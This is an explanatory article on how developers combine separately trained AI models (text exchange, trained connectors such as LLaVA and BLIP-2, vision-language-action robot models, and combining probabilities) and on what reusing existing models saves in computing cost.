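# Combining specialised AI models into more general systems: economic incentives, new capabilities and risks

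## What does it mean to combine specialised AI models?

Many AI products combine several models that different teams trained on different data for different purposes. For instance, a phone app for blind people may use one model to interpret the camera image, another to write an answer and a third to speak it aloud. Developers can instead train one large model that takes in pictures, text and sound together.

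Anyone who builds, buys or regulates AI has reason to ask why developers combine specialised models when they could train a single model, whether a combination can do things that none of its parts could, and whether it brings dangers that tests of the separate parts would miss. The answers depend a good deal on what counts as a "model", a "combination" and "new", and people in the field use all three words loosely.

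### Specialised and general models

Nearly all the models in question are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. A training algorithm sets the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting them when the output is wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The weights then usually stay fixed, and engineers call each later use of the network "inference". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day model as its trained weights plus its architecture, the exact specification of how those weights turn an input into an output. This definition excludes the user's question and any database the model consults.

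It is harder to define a specialised model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers two features that a regulator could look at, the breadth of the training data and the range of tasks the model can serve. A model trained on weather records, or one that generates only music, would count as narrow. The paper concedes that both features are vague. Foundation models are at the broad end. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. They are called "foundation" models because they are unfinished. A developer adapts one by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) or by writing instructions for it.

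Specialised and general-purpose models differ less than their names suggest. CLIP, one of the original examples of a foundation model, was trained on broad data and scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, but it cannot write a sentence. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt it to many problems in biology. "Specialised" is therefore best read as a relative term. A model is specialised with respect to a larger task if it lacks something the task needs. Even a very capable language model is specialised in this sense when the task involves a photograph it cannot process.

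### An assistant for a blind user

A component model is a separately trained model that a developer uses as one part of a larger system. Composition means combining component models with each other, or with tools such as a search engine, so that they work on one task.

Suppose a blind user holds a packet of biscuits up to a phone and asks whether a guest with a peanut allergy can eat them. The phone's dictation feature turns the question into text. (Dictation is itself a trained model, but the example is easier to follow with three.)

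| Component model | Takes in | Gives out | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | The photograph | The words on the label, among them "groundnut oil" | Any grasp of the question |
| Language model | The question and the words on the label | A sentence: the biscuits contain groundnut oil, which comes from peanuts | Access to the photograph |
| Speech generator | The sentence | The sentence as sound | Any means of checking the answer |

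Only the combined system can turn a photograph and a question into a spoken warning. The vision model can read the decisive word but can't connect it with the guest, which the language model could do if it had the word.

Systems roughly like this already exist. In *Socratic Models*, Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022) combined vision, language and audio models by having them exchange text, with no further training, and suggested that the resulting picture descriptions could help people with low vision. In *VisionAssist*, Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera (2026) built a smartphone assistant without training any models themselves. A speech recogniser transcribes a request such as "find my keys". The app then sends the object's name and a camera image to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts both pictures and text, and a speech generator reads out the reply.

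The app's instructions limit Gemini to two sentences because somebody has to listen to the result. This is typical of composition, where an output that is fine by itself may not suit the next part of the system. *Sighted by Default* (2025), which began with a study of 15 blind and low-vision users, likewise found that fast replies were not enough and made brevity a design principle.

VisionAssist also differs from the biscuit example in that one model handles both seeing and answering, so the system combines only that model and the two speech components.

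A compound AI system is software that combines at least one model with other parts, such as further models, search or code execution. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) popularised the term in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write such a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the set of other components and *D* the design that connects them. The notation is only shorthand, but it shows that two systems with identical parts can behave differently because *D* differs.

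A product's name often doesn't show whether it is a model or a system. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, which Sun and colleagues quote, a model likewise becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

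### What composition is not

The alternative to combining specialised models is to train one model on everything. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses self-driving cars to show how similar the two approaches can be. A carmaker that wants to detect objects on the road can train a separate network for each type of sensor and combine their predictions, or it can train a single network on all the sensor signals. The two designs differ in how the developer builds them, but either can do the job, and a passenger could not tell which one the car uses.

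Some designs can be classed as either a single model or a combination of models. A developer may take a finished language model, attach a separately trained image model through a small trained connector, and ship the result as one product. Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as a single model when they produce one inference together and cannot produce it alone, so the product could well count as one model under their test. It is also a combination, because it was built from separately trained models. Regulators have good reason to care about the product as shipped, but anyone asking whether joining separate models pays, or what it adds, has to classify the product by how it was built.

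Running many copies of one model differs from combining specialised models, although much of the literature groups the two together. Zaharia and colleagues count multiple calls to one model as a compound system. One of their examples is Google's result for its Gemini model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Google sampled 32 worked answers per question and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. The score was 90.04%, against 83.7% when the model saw five solved examples and answered without the sampling procedure. Only one model was involved. The same is true of a team of agents that run on the same weights but are assigned different roles, even though *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers often use "multi-agent system" and "compound AI system" interchangeably. Repeated calls to one model become composition when a different component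 is added, such as a program that runs each piece of code the model writes and discards the failures.

Fine-tuning falls outside too, and Chen and colleagues exclude it explicitly: it changes a model without joining it to anything.

Many large language models contain "mixture of experts" layers, each with many sub-networks, called experts, and a learned switch that sends each word fragment to a few of them. This keeps the computation per word low. The name is misleading because it suggests a panel of separate specialists, when the experts and the switch normally learn together in one training run. Sun and colleagues count the whole as one model because the experts do not operate separately.

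The experts also do not correspond neatly to subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, examined five trained models and found that the deeper layers used nearly the same experts for texts with unrelated meanings, especially in reasoning models. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports a related test on the Pile, a large text collection divided by source, and its results count against the idea that experts match those divisions. However, *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites early studies of multilingual models in which certain experts mostly served certain languages. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) may reconcile these findings. It reports that individual neurons specialise by subject and cluster in a few experts, but that the neurons for different subjects overlap. If so, an engineer could not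 remove a single "chemistry expert" and use it in another model.

### Orchestrators, routers and harnesses

A combined system needs an orchestrator, a model or program that splits a task, decides which component handles each piece and when, and assembles the results. In the biscuit example, a few lines of ordinary code would be enough, because the order is always from photograph to label to answer to speech. In ChatGPT Plus, as Zaharia and colleagues described it in 2024, the language model chose during a conversation whether to search the web, run code or call an image generator. A model as orchestrator can handle requests that nobody planned for, but it is less predictable than a fixed script and can make bad choices.

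A router only chooses which of several models handles each request, usually to save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. (The switch inside a mixture-of-experts layer is also called a router, but it is a different thing.) A system that only routes can't answer a request that all its models would fail, because every answer comes from one of those models.

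"Harness" is the newest of these terms, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the concept as still consolidating. Here it means the software around a model that manages its context, its tools and repeated calls to it. Context is the material the model is given at a particular step, such as instructions, earlier results and retrieved documents. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the repeating cycle of reasoning, acting and observing as essential, since without it the system answers once and stops. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) emphasises context, and defines the harness by its aim of supplying everything useful and nothing misleading at each step. The widest definition, in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), covers all code and configuration outside the model, including the rules that decide which model handles which subtask.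 That definition includes the orchestrator and the router. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing systems, because a better harness can improve a system that still uses the same single model.

### When a capability counts as new

CSET notes that compound systems can improve performance on a model's existing tasks and make new tasks possible. Reports of progress tend not to distinguish between the two. Under a stricter definition, a combination has a new capability only if it reliably performs a task that none of its parts performs alone with the same amount of computation.

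The condition about effort is needed because repeated attempts alone can improve results a lot. Zaharia and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that draws many attempts from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. If a developer then adds a second model and compares the new system with a single attempt by the first, the measured improvement will include the gain from the extra attempts as well as any gain from the second model. A fair test gives the best single part the same budget as the whole system, measured in attempts, running time or processor use.

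"Reliably" has no agreed threshold. Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera tested their assistant on five images of each of ten household and office objects, and it located the object correctly in 42 of the 50 images (84%). Most failures came in clutter or poor light. That accuracy is probably good enough for finding a mug but plainly not for an allergy warning, and a test of 50 images could not establish the accuracy such a warning would need.

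The biscuit assistant easily meets the remaining condition, since a text-only model cannot process an image of a label, however much computing it uses. Strictly speaking, VisionAssist meets it too, because Gemini 2.5 Flash as the app uses it returns text and the speech generator cannot process images. But one component already had most of the abilities an observer would find impressive in VisionAssist. So we can use the definition to determine whether a capability is new, but not how much combining the models contributed. To assess that, we have to look at how much the best component can do alone.

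Much of the benefit of combining models comes from doing existing tasks better or more cheaply. For example, Zeng and colleagues combined models to caption pictures without any further training. Their system scored 44.5 on a standard measure of agreement with captions written by people, compared with 18.0 for the best earlier method without task-specific training. A system that other researchers had trained for captioning scored far higher, at 152.4. Zeng and colleagues' video work comes closer to a new capability. They turned first-person footage into a written log of events, which a language model then used to answer open questions, such as why the wearer had gone to the front porch that day. This required both models, because the language model could not process video and the vision model could not reason about the question.

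The new capabilities described above are identified by comparing a whole system with its parts, which differs from how researchers usually identify "emergent" abilities. Bommasani and colleagues use "emergent" for behaviour that arises from training without anyone having built it in. Their main example compares GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, with GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, which its developers had neither trained it to do nor expected. This ability also helps developers combine models. Because a large language model can pick up a task from its prompt, a developer can give it the words from a biscuit packet and a question about peanuts, and get a usable answer without retraining anything.

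## How are separately trained models joined?

Two models that different teams trained separately can't normally use each other's internal results. A vision model turns a photograph into long lists of numbers and a language model does the same with words, but neither was trained to make its numbers correspond to the other's. Developers have four main ways around this. They can have the models exchange ordinary text, train a small module to translate one model's numbers into the other's, or leave the models as they are and combine only their final outputs. In robotics, they often attach a new part that reads the internal results of a vision-language model and produces movements.

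### Exchanging text

Like the biscuit assistant, the captioning system that Zeng and colleagues built in 2022 works by text exchange, but it is a fuller example because text passes in both directions. It pairs GPT-3 with a vision model that, like CLIP, only scores how well a text fits a picture. The system produces a caption in four steps.

1. The vision model scores the picture against prepared lists of places, objects and image types (photo, cartoon, sketch or painting), and against six phrases for the number of people in it.
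2. A script copies the highest-scoring entries into a template with blanks for the place, the objects and so on. The template ends with a request for a short caption.
3. GPT-3 writes 20 candidate captions.
4. The vision model scores each candidate against the original picture, and the script returns the best one.

The models exchange only words. Joining them means writing the lists and the template by hand, and small changes to these can affect the results a lot. For example, adding three sample captions to the prompt raised the system's captioning score from 44.5 to 76.3.

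The language model receives only what the vision model's lists can express. Zeng and colleagues report that their system seldom captured details such as shirt colours, facial expressions and the spatial relations between objects. For one picture, a system trained for captioning produced "A wooden table sitting in front of a window." Their system described a pleasant, sunny dining area, which may be a fair summary but leaves out the table and the window.

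Another of their experiments gives some idea of the size of the loss. The system had to caption pictures in articles, using a prompt that included the article's text. It scored 38.9. When the researchers added the dataset's own description of each picture, it scored 93.8, so GPT-3 could evidently write good captions from good descriptions. But GPT-3 did about as well as the joined system when given only the article, perhaps because captions follow their articles closely or because the test data was in its training text. Either way, an accurate caption is weak evidence that any useful information passed between the models.

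Li, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *Composing Ensembles of Pre-trained Models via Iterative Consensus* that information in a chain of this kind flows one way, so a later model cannot correct an earlier one. If the vision model misreads "groundnut" as "coconut", the language model in the biscuit assistant cannot detect the error. The captioning system partly avoids this problem because its vision model scores the finished captions, but that model can only choose among captions that GPT-3 based on the original description. Li and colleagues add that each new kind of exchange needs its own template, and that text is insufficient for tasks such as continuous robot control. However, a person can read everything that passes between the models, which makes mistakes fairly easy to trace.

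### Trained connectors

A language model first converts each token (a word or a fragment of one) into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. All later calculations use the embeddings, so a developer can skip the conversion and insert lists of the same length that correspond to no word. A connector produces such lists from a picture.

The simplest connector is a single grid of learned numbers, a matrix *W*. A vision encoder, the part of a vision model that turns pictures into numbers, divides the picture into patches and produces a list of numbers *z* for each patch. The connector then calculates

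*h* = *Wz*

The result *h* is a pseudo-token. It is as long as a word's embedding and is used in the input in the same way, but it represents a patch of the picture. Suppose that *z* is (2, 1) and that the language model's embeddings have three numbers. If the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, −1), then *h* is (2, 3, 1). In real models, these lists often have a thousand numbers or more.

Developers find *W* by training on captioned pictures. The language model receives the pseudo-tokens and an instruction to describe the picture, and the training algorithm compares the model's predicted words with the real caption. The algorithm then adjusts *W* but keeps both models frozen, meaning that their weights do not change. After many examples, *W* produces pseudo-tokens that lead the language model to predict roughly the right words.

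Some earlier connectors were more complicated. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) inserted new layers between the existing layers of a frozen language model. A separate module condensed any picture or video into 64 lists of numbers, which the new layers used as the model generated each word. Untrained layers could easily have ruined the model's output, so the researchers multiplied the output of each new layer by tanh(*α*), where *α* is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the combined model at first produced the same text as the original, and pictures and videos affected the text only as training moved *α* away from zero.

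*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) left the inside of the language model unchanged and placed the pseudo-tokens in front of the user's question. Its connector reduced each picture to 32 lists of 768 numbers, less than a tenth as many numbers as it received from one of the vision encoders used, which produced 257 lists of 1,024. The researchers wanted this bottleneck because it forced the connector to keep what was relevant to the text and drop the rest. They also trained the connector to match pictures with text before attaching any language model, because they had found that training it to generate captions was not enough by itself.

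In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) reduced the connector to the single matrix *W* in a model called LLaVA. They first trained *W* alone on 595,000 captioned pictures. Then they trained *W* and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures, keeping only the vision encoder frozen. GPT-4 had written those examples from captions and the coordinates of objects, without the pictures themselves, so the examples presumably lack some visual details that this text left out.

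*Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the combination of encoder, connector and language model as now the standard design. *VisionPangu* (2026) describes a small model built this way, whose connector is a network of several layers instead of a single matrix. Parts of one combined model can be reused in another. VisionPangu's developers took the vision encoder from InternVL3-2B, a finished vision-language model, trained it further and connected it to a language model called OpenPangu-Embedded-1B.

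In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested a small connector on a very large language model. They work at Baseten, which sells hosting for AI models. They took a vision encoder of about 400 million weights from the model Kimi K2.6 and joined it to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion weights. They froze both and trained only the connector, which has 50 million weights. They trained it first on about 131,000 conversations about pictures and then on 16,384 maths problems shown as images, with rewards for correct answers. They also trained a connector for a second language model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, and tested each system with and without the pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro, consist of questions from many academic subjects, while BLINK tests visual skills such as judging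 depth.

| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, no pictures | GLM-5.2, pictures | Nemotron, no pictures | Nemotron, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one picture | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several pictures | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The runs without pictures are important because a language model can answer many of these questions from the wording. GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro with the connector, but only 14.5 points of that came from access to the pictures. On MMMU, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7% in accounting, where the picture often contains figures that the question does not repeat, but fell slightly in art.

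GLM-5.2 gained almost nothing on questions with several pictures, and 44.5% of its responses to them contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7% when it received the same questions without pictures. The connector had trained only on single pictures. Lee and colleagues conclude that such training does not produce the ability to compare pictures, although Nemotron's gain of 8.8 points suggests that this conclusion is too strong. On a BLINK task about which surface reflects more light, GLM-5.2 scored 14.1 points lower with the picture than without it.

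*MS-Resampler* (2026) points out that when both models are frozen, the connector determines what visual information reaches the language model. Lee and colleagues' experiments support this. They trained the GLM-5.2 connector further on 1,000 examples of matching a point in one picture to the same point in another. Accuracy on the corresponding BLINK task, with each question's pictures merged into one, rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. Neither large model had changed, so the vision encoder must already have supplied the necessary information, but the original connector had not passed it on in a form that GLM-5.2 could use.

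A connector can also alter a language model's behaviour in ways largely unrelated to images. In the first phase of training, the sample answers left the space for the model's reasoning empty, and the connectors learned this pattern. After this phase, only 19% of the smallest tested system's responses on MMMU-Pro included any reasoning, even though the frozen language model could still reason. Training on the maths problems restored the reasoning. Lee and colleagues compare the connector's output to instructions in a prompt, and warn that a stronger prompt can override any behaviour trained into the connector. Their results come from single training runs and multiple-choice tests, so they do not establish how well such a system would handle open questions.

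Replacing one of the models means fitting a new connector. Lee and colleagues tried to shorten the work by starting from the connector Kimi's own language model used. They calculated the best linear conversion from that model's embeddings to the new model's, using the 95,369 tokens the models had in common. For the Qwen3 family of smaller language models, the error was between 0.77 and 0.89, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the error from predicting all zeros. The conversion gave training only a rough starting point.

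### From camera image to motor command

Models that exchange text can control a robot in a limited way. In a simulation, Zeng and colleagues had an object detector list the blocks and bowls on a table. A language model turned a person's request into steps, such as putting the red block on the blue one, and a control model carried out each step. This requires a control model already trained to respond to such phrases. Closing a gripper on a cup takes exact joint values many times a second, and sentences are a clumsy way to send them.

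Many robotics developers therefore build vision-language-action models, in which an action generator directly uses a vision-language model's internal results. *A1* (2026) describes an open-source example. The model's vision-language part started out as Molmo, an existing model trained on pictures and text, and its action generator has about 400 million weights. If someone tells the robot to put a cup on a tray, the action generator uses the vision-language part's internal results to produce the robot's movements.

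The cameras supply pictures, and sensors report the gripper's position and the angles of the joints. The vision-language model processes the pictures together with the instruction. *AdaVLA* (2026) describes the common design, in which the vision-language model stores intermediate results as it works (its "key-value cache") and the action generator uses them while producing the movement. The vision-language model therefore does not have to describe the cup in words. In principle, the stored results can convey the angle of the cup's handle even if the instruction does not mention it.

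The action generator produces a chunk of movement at once. If the arm needs seven numbers at each moment and the chunk covers 20 moments, that makes 140 numbers. The generator starts with 140 random numbers and turns them into a movement step by step, using a technique called flow matching. To train it, developers take a recorded movement *A* from a demonstration and mix it with random noise *ε*:

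*A*<sub>*τ*</sub> = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

Here *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The generator receives the mixture and the information from the vision-language model, and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement.

When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to aim for. The generator predicts a direction from the noise, moves a short way along it, and repeats. Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.4 and the random starting value is −0.6. A perfect generator would predict a direction of 1.0 every time, and ten steps of one tenth each would bring the value to 0.4. The robot's control software then drives the motors to the values in the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the process starts again.

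Only the vision and language part of such a system is strictly a component model. The action generator learns from demonstrations, using the other part's results, so in some ways it resembles a very large connector. The two parts are more closely integrated in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) than in A1, because they share attention layers, where a model relates the pieces of its input to one another. Training can also combine the robot demonstrations with other data, in which case it penalises wrong word predictions as well as wrong movements.

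The repeated steps take time, and the cup may have moved before they finish. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent movements instead of from noise. *MambaAct* (2026) keeps the vision and language part of π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, but replaces its action generator with one a tenth of the size. It also adds a compressor between the two, which condenses the vision-language model's results into a short signal so that the generator doesn't have to process all of them at every step. The time spent turning noise into movement fell by 64.8% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and by 58.8% on real robots. Average success on LIBERO rose by about one percentage point over three training runs.

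A gain of one point is small, but if compression did no harm, the original generator probably had access to much more detail than these tasks required. The experiment also shows that developers can replace the action generator and keep the rest of the system, provided they train the new generator. However, changing how the models are joined can't supply information the robot never collected. The inputs *A1* lists don't include force, so the system can detect a cup slipping in the gripper only from the pictures or the joint positions.

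### Combining outputs

A router sends each request to one model, and nothing passes between the models. The developer can write the router's rules by hand or train a small classifier on records of which model did well on which requests. The system loses whatever the other models would have contributed, and when a question looks easier than it is, the router can send it to a model that is too weak to answer it well.

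A language model acting as orchestrator typically writes the name of a component and an input for it. Software then runs the component and adds the result to the model's context as text. Liu and colleagues list Visual ChatGPT and ViperGPT among the early systems that used a language model to coordinate other models. The models still mostly exchange text, so the same losses occur, and the orchestrator may also choose an unsuitable component.

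Developers can also have one model make proposals and others score them. Li and colleagues, who criticised one-way text exchange, built systems in which each scorer gives a proposal a penalty and the system searches for the proposal with the lowest total. To generate pictures, they used a model that turns noise into an image over many steps. At each step, the scorers, including CLIP, rated the unfinished image, and the system adjusted it to improve the combined rating, so the scorers could correct the generator along the way.

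This required no training, but it needed access to the scorers' internal calculations. With three scorers, the system reached 35.0 on the Inception Score, which rewards distinct images, against 25.9 with the best single scorer. But on another common measure, which compares generated images with real ones, the two setups scored almost the same.

Du and Kaelbling (2024), in *Compositional Generative Modeling*, describe a more formal way to combine outputs, which is to multiply probabilities. If model *i* gives an outcome *x* the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), then the combination gives it

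*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose a smudge covers part of a word on the biscuit packet. The vision model rates three readings by their shape, and the language model rates them by how well they fit a list of ingredients.

| Reading | Vision model | Language model | Product | Rescaled |
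|---|---|---|---|---|
| doughnut oil | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| groundnut oil | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.152 | 0.68 |
| coconut oil | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.27 |

The combination ranks groundnut oil first, although neither model did. Multiplication favours outcomes that are at least plausible under every model, because a very low probability from one model almost rules an outcome out. This is useful for eliminating doughnut oil, but harmful when the low probability is wrong, because the other model can hardly compensate for it.

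Multiplying the models' probabilities also assumes that the models are independent sources of evidence. Suppose two models learned the same mistake from the same web pages, and each gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. The products are 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.69, even though the second model added no new evidence.

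The calculation is easy when there is a fixed list of candidates. Zeng and colleagues used a similar method to match videos with captions, multiplying a score for how well each caption fitted the images by a score for how well it fitted the speech. The right caption came first for 44.7% of videos, up from 40.3% with the images alone. Among videos with a lot of speech, adding the speech score raised the figure from 41.5% to 54.9%.

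Generating something new from a product is much harder. Language models produce text one token at a time, and Du and Kaelbling explain why multiplying two models' probabilities for each token gives the wrong result. Suppose two models are completing a two-word phrase, and both give "red" and "white" equal probability as the first word. After "red", one model always continues with "wine" and the other always with "brick". After "white", both always continue with "wine". The only phrase both models can produce is "white wine", so the true product gives it a probability of 1. But a system that multiplies token by token will start with "red" half the time, and every possible second word will then have a probability of zero. To choose the first word correctly, the system would have to add up the products for all possible continuations, and longer texts have far too many.

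Image generators that start from noise have a similar problem, since adding two models' adjustments at each step does not lead to the true product either. Du and Kaelbling's remedy is to make several corrective adjustments at each noise level before moving to the next, which takes more computation. They derive this method by writing each probability as *e* to the power of minus a penalty, so that multiplying probabilities amounts to adding penalties. Li and colleagues' search for the lowest total penalty is therefore a search for the most probable outcome of a product.

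Developers can multiply two language models' next-token probabilities only if both models divide text into the same tokens. For proprietary models, developers often cannot obtain the probabilities. In such cases, Du and Kaelbling suggest having the models exchange text instead, with each receiving the others' written answers as context.

Costs vary a good deal from one project to another, so the comparison below is only rough.

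| Method | Cost to build | Information lost | Ease of swapping a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text exchange | Low: prompts and a script, with no training | Anything the sending model does not put into words | Easy, though the new model may need a different template |
| Trained connector | Moderate: training for a small module, and sometimes for the language model too | Anything the connector compresses away or has not learned to convey | Moderate: a new model needs a new or retrained connector |
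| Action generator on a vision-language model | High: robot demonstrations and training for a large module | Less than with text, though a compressor may discard detail | Hard: a new part needs further training on robot data |
| Combined outputs | Low for a simple router or for scoring a fixed list; higher for generating from a product | Everything except the final answers, scores or probabilities | Easy for routers; for products, the models must assign probabilities to the same outcomes |

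## What does a developer save by reusing existing models?

Joining two finished models usually costs a small fraction of what it cost to train them. A combined system can also save money by sending easy work to a cheap model and by letting its developer improve one part without rebuilding the rest. These savings depend on how often people use the system and how closely its parts rely on each other.

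### Training the connector instead of the models

Developers often use GPU-hours to measure how much computing training takes. A GPU is the kind of processor that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

The largest version of BLIP-2, the 2023 system that reduces each picture to 32 lists of numbers, has 12.1 billion weights. Li and colleagues trained only 108 million of them (0.9%) and took the rest from existing models. Training took less than nine days on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or less than 3,456 GPU-hours. BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on a set of questions about pictures without training on that test, while Flamingo, which had 10.2 billion newly trained weights, scored 56.3%. Flamingo did better on questions that required outside knowledge (50.6% against 45.9%), which Li and colleagues attribute to its much larger language model.

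LLaVA took far less computing to train. Liu and colleagues needed at most 14 hours on eight A100s, or 112 GPU-hours, even though they trained the whole language model along with the connector in the second phase. The share of weights that developers train is therefore a poor guide to how much computing they need. The amount of data matters more. BLIP-2's training set had 129 million images, while LLaVA's two sets had about 750,000 examples in total. Freezing a language model also saves less computing than one might expect, because training a connector in front of it still requires running every example through the language model and then tracing the error back through it to work out how the connector should change.

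The table compares the computing time needed to join models with the time needed to train them. The figures for CLIP and the Llama models come from *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), a paper about identifying vehicles in radar images. It gives CLIP's total as 1.87 million GPU-hours, but the 256 GPUs and 228 hours it lists multiply to about 58,000. The figure for LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, comes from *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), which reports 40 minutes on four GPUs for the connector and 8.5 hours on eight GPUs for the second phase.

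| Training run | Type of GPU | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Joining: LLaVA-1.5 | H100 | 71 |
| Joining: LLaVA | A100 | 112 |
| Joining: BLIP-2, largest version | A100 | under 3,500 |
| Joining: LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, main phase | A800 | 11,400 |
| Component: CLIP | V100 | 58,000 |
| Component: Llama 1, 65 billion weights | A100 | 1.0 million |
| Component: Llama 2, 70 billion weights | A100 | 1.7 million |
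| Component: Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | H100 | 30.8 million |

LLaVA's vision encoder came from CLIP, which took about 500 times as many GPU-hours to train as LLaVA's developers spent joining the encoder to a language model. CLIP was trained on V100 GPUs, which are older and slower than the A100s used for LLaVA. But even if one A100 did the work of four V100s, the joining would have taken less than 1% of the compute used to train CLIP.

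*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a way to build vision-language models for $16,000 of computing, starting from Qwen3, a finished language model, and a vision encoder that had already trained on 450 million images. The paper calls this building "entirely from scratch", which is misleading because both parts were already trained. The developers briefly trained only the connector between them, then trained every weight in the system, and the main phase took 3.7 days on 128 GPUs. The version with 8 billion weights beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, on 18 of 27 tests.

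The $16,000 leaves out the cost of training the parts, which can be roughly estimated from Llama 2. Training a model with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion on the same text would take about 190,000 GPU-hours, and the main phase of joining would add only 6% to that. The true share is probably smaller, since newer language models usually train on more text. Developers save this money if they can download the parts for free, but if they have to train the parts first, they save only when they reuse them in later systems.

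Developers can avoid training altogether by having ready-made models exchange text, but each use may cost more. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) describes a robot navigation system that works this way, calling large models through an online service. The paper compares it with NavFoM, a navigation model that other developers fine-tuned on 56 H100 GPUs for about 72 hours. That training took roughly 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations, while a full evaluation of Uni-LaViRA, with 600 navigation attempts across six tasks, takes about 10<sup>19</sup>. The training took as much computing as about 570 evaluations, and a typical research project runs a few dozen at most.

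A business could pass that point quickly. A fleet of 1,000 robots making ten trips a day would reach 342,000 navigation attempts, the equivalent of 570 evaluations, in 35 days. The actual break-even point would come later, because the comparison leaves out the cost of running NavFoM after training. If training costs *F*, and each use costs *v* with the trained model and *m* with the ready-made ones, the trained model becomes cheaper after *F*/(*m* − *v*) uses.

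### One large model or a hundred smaller ones

Eric Drexler claims more broadly in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) that a training budget goes much further when developers spend it on many specialised models instead of one large one. He proposed in 2019 that general AI could consist of many coordinated services.

During training, the computer runs each token of text through the model's weights. The computing needed, *K*, therefore grows with the number of weights *N* multiplied by the number of tokens *D*:

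*K* ∝ *N* × *D*

Drexler assumes that developers increase the amount of text in proportion to the size of the model. If they use *k* tokens per weight, then *D* = *kN*, and

*K* ∝ *kN*<sup>2</sup>

A model with a tenth of the weights then needs a hundredth of the computing to train. The computing used to train one model with 500 billion weights would be enough to train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The smaller models would also be 10 to 100 times cheaper to run. The table shows this for 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, with the same total amount of computing in every row.

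| Models | Weights in total | Text per model | Text in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 500 billion weights | 500 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| 100 with 50 billion weights | 5 trillion | 1 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
| 10,000 with 5 billion weights | 50 trillion | 100 billion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that training text grows in proportion to model size. If developers trained every model on the same 10 trillion tokens, computing would grow only in proportion to *N*, and the budget would be enough for 10 models instead of 100. Developers do not always keep the ratio of text to weights fixed. The largest Llama 2 had only 8% more weights than the largest Llama 1 but took 70% more GPU-hours, mainly because Meta trained it on more text.

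Another problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that a hundred specialised models need ten times as much text in total as the single large one. A trillion tokens about cardiology would be hard to find, so in practice the models would train on much of the same general text, and each would relearn the same grammar, arithmetic and common facts.

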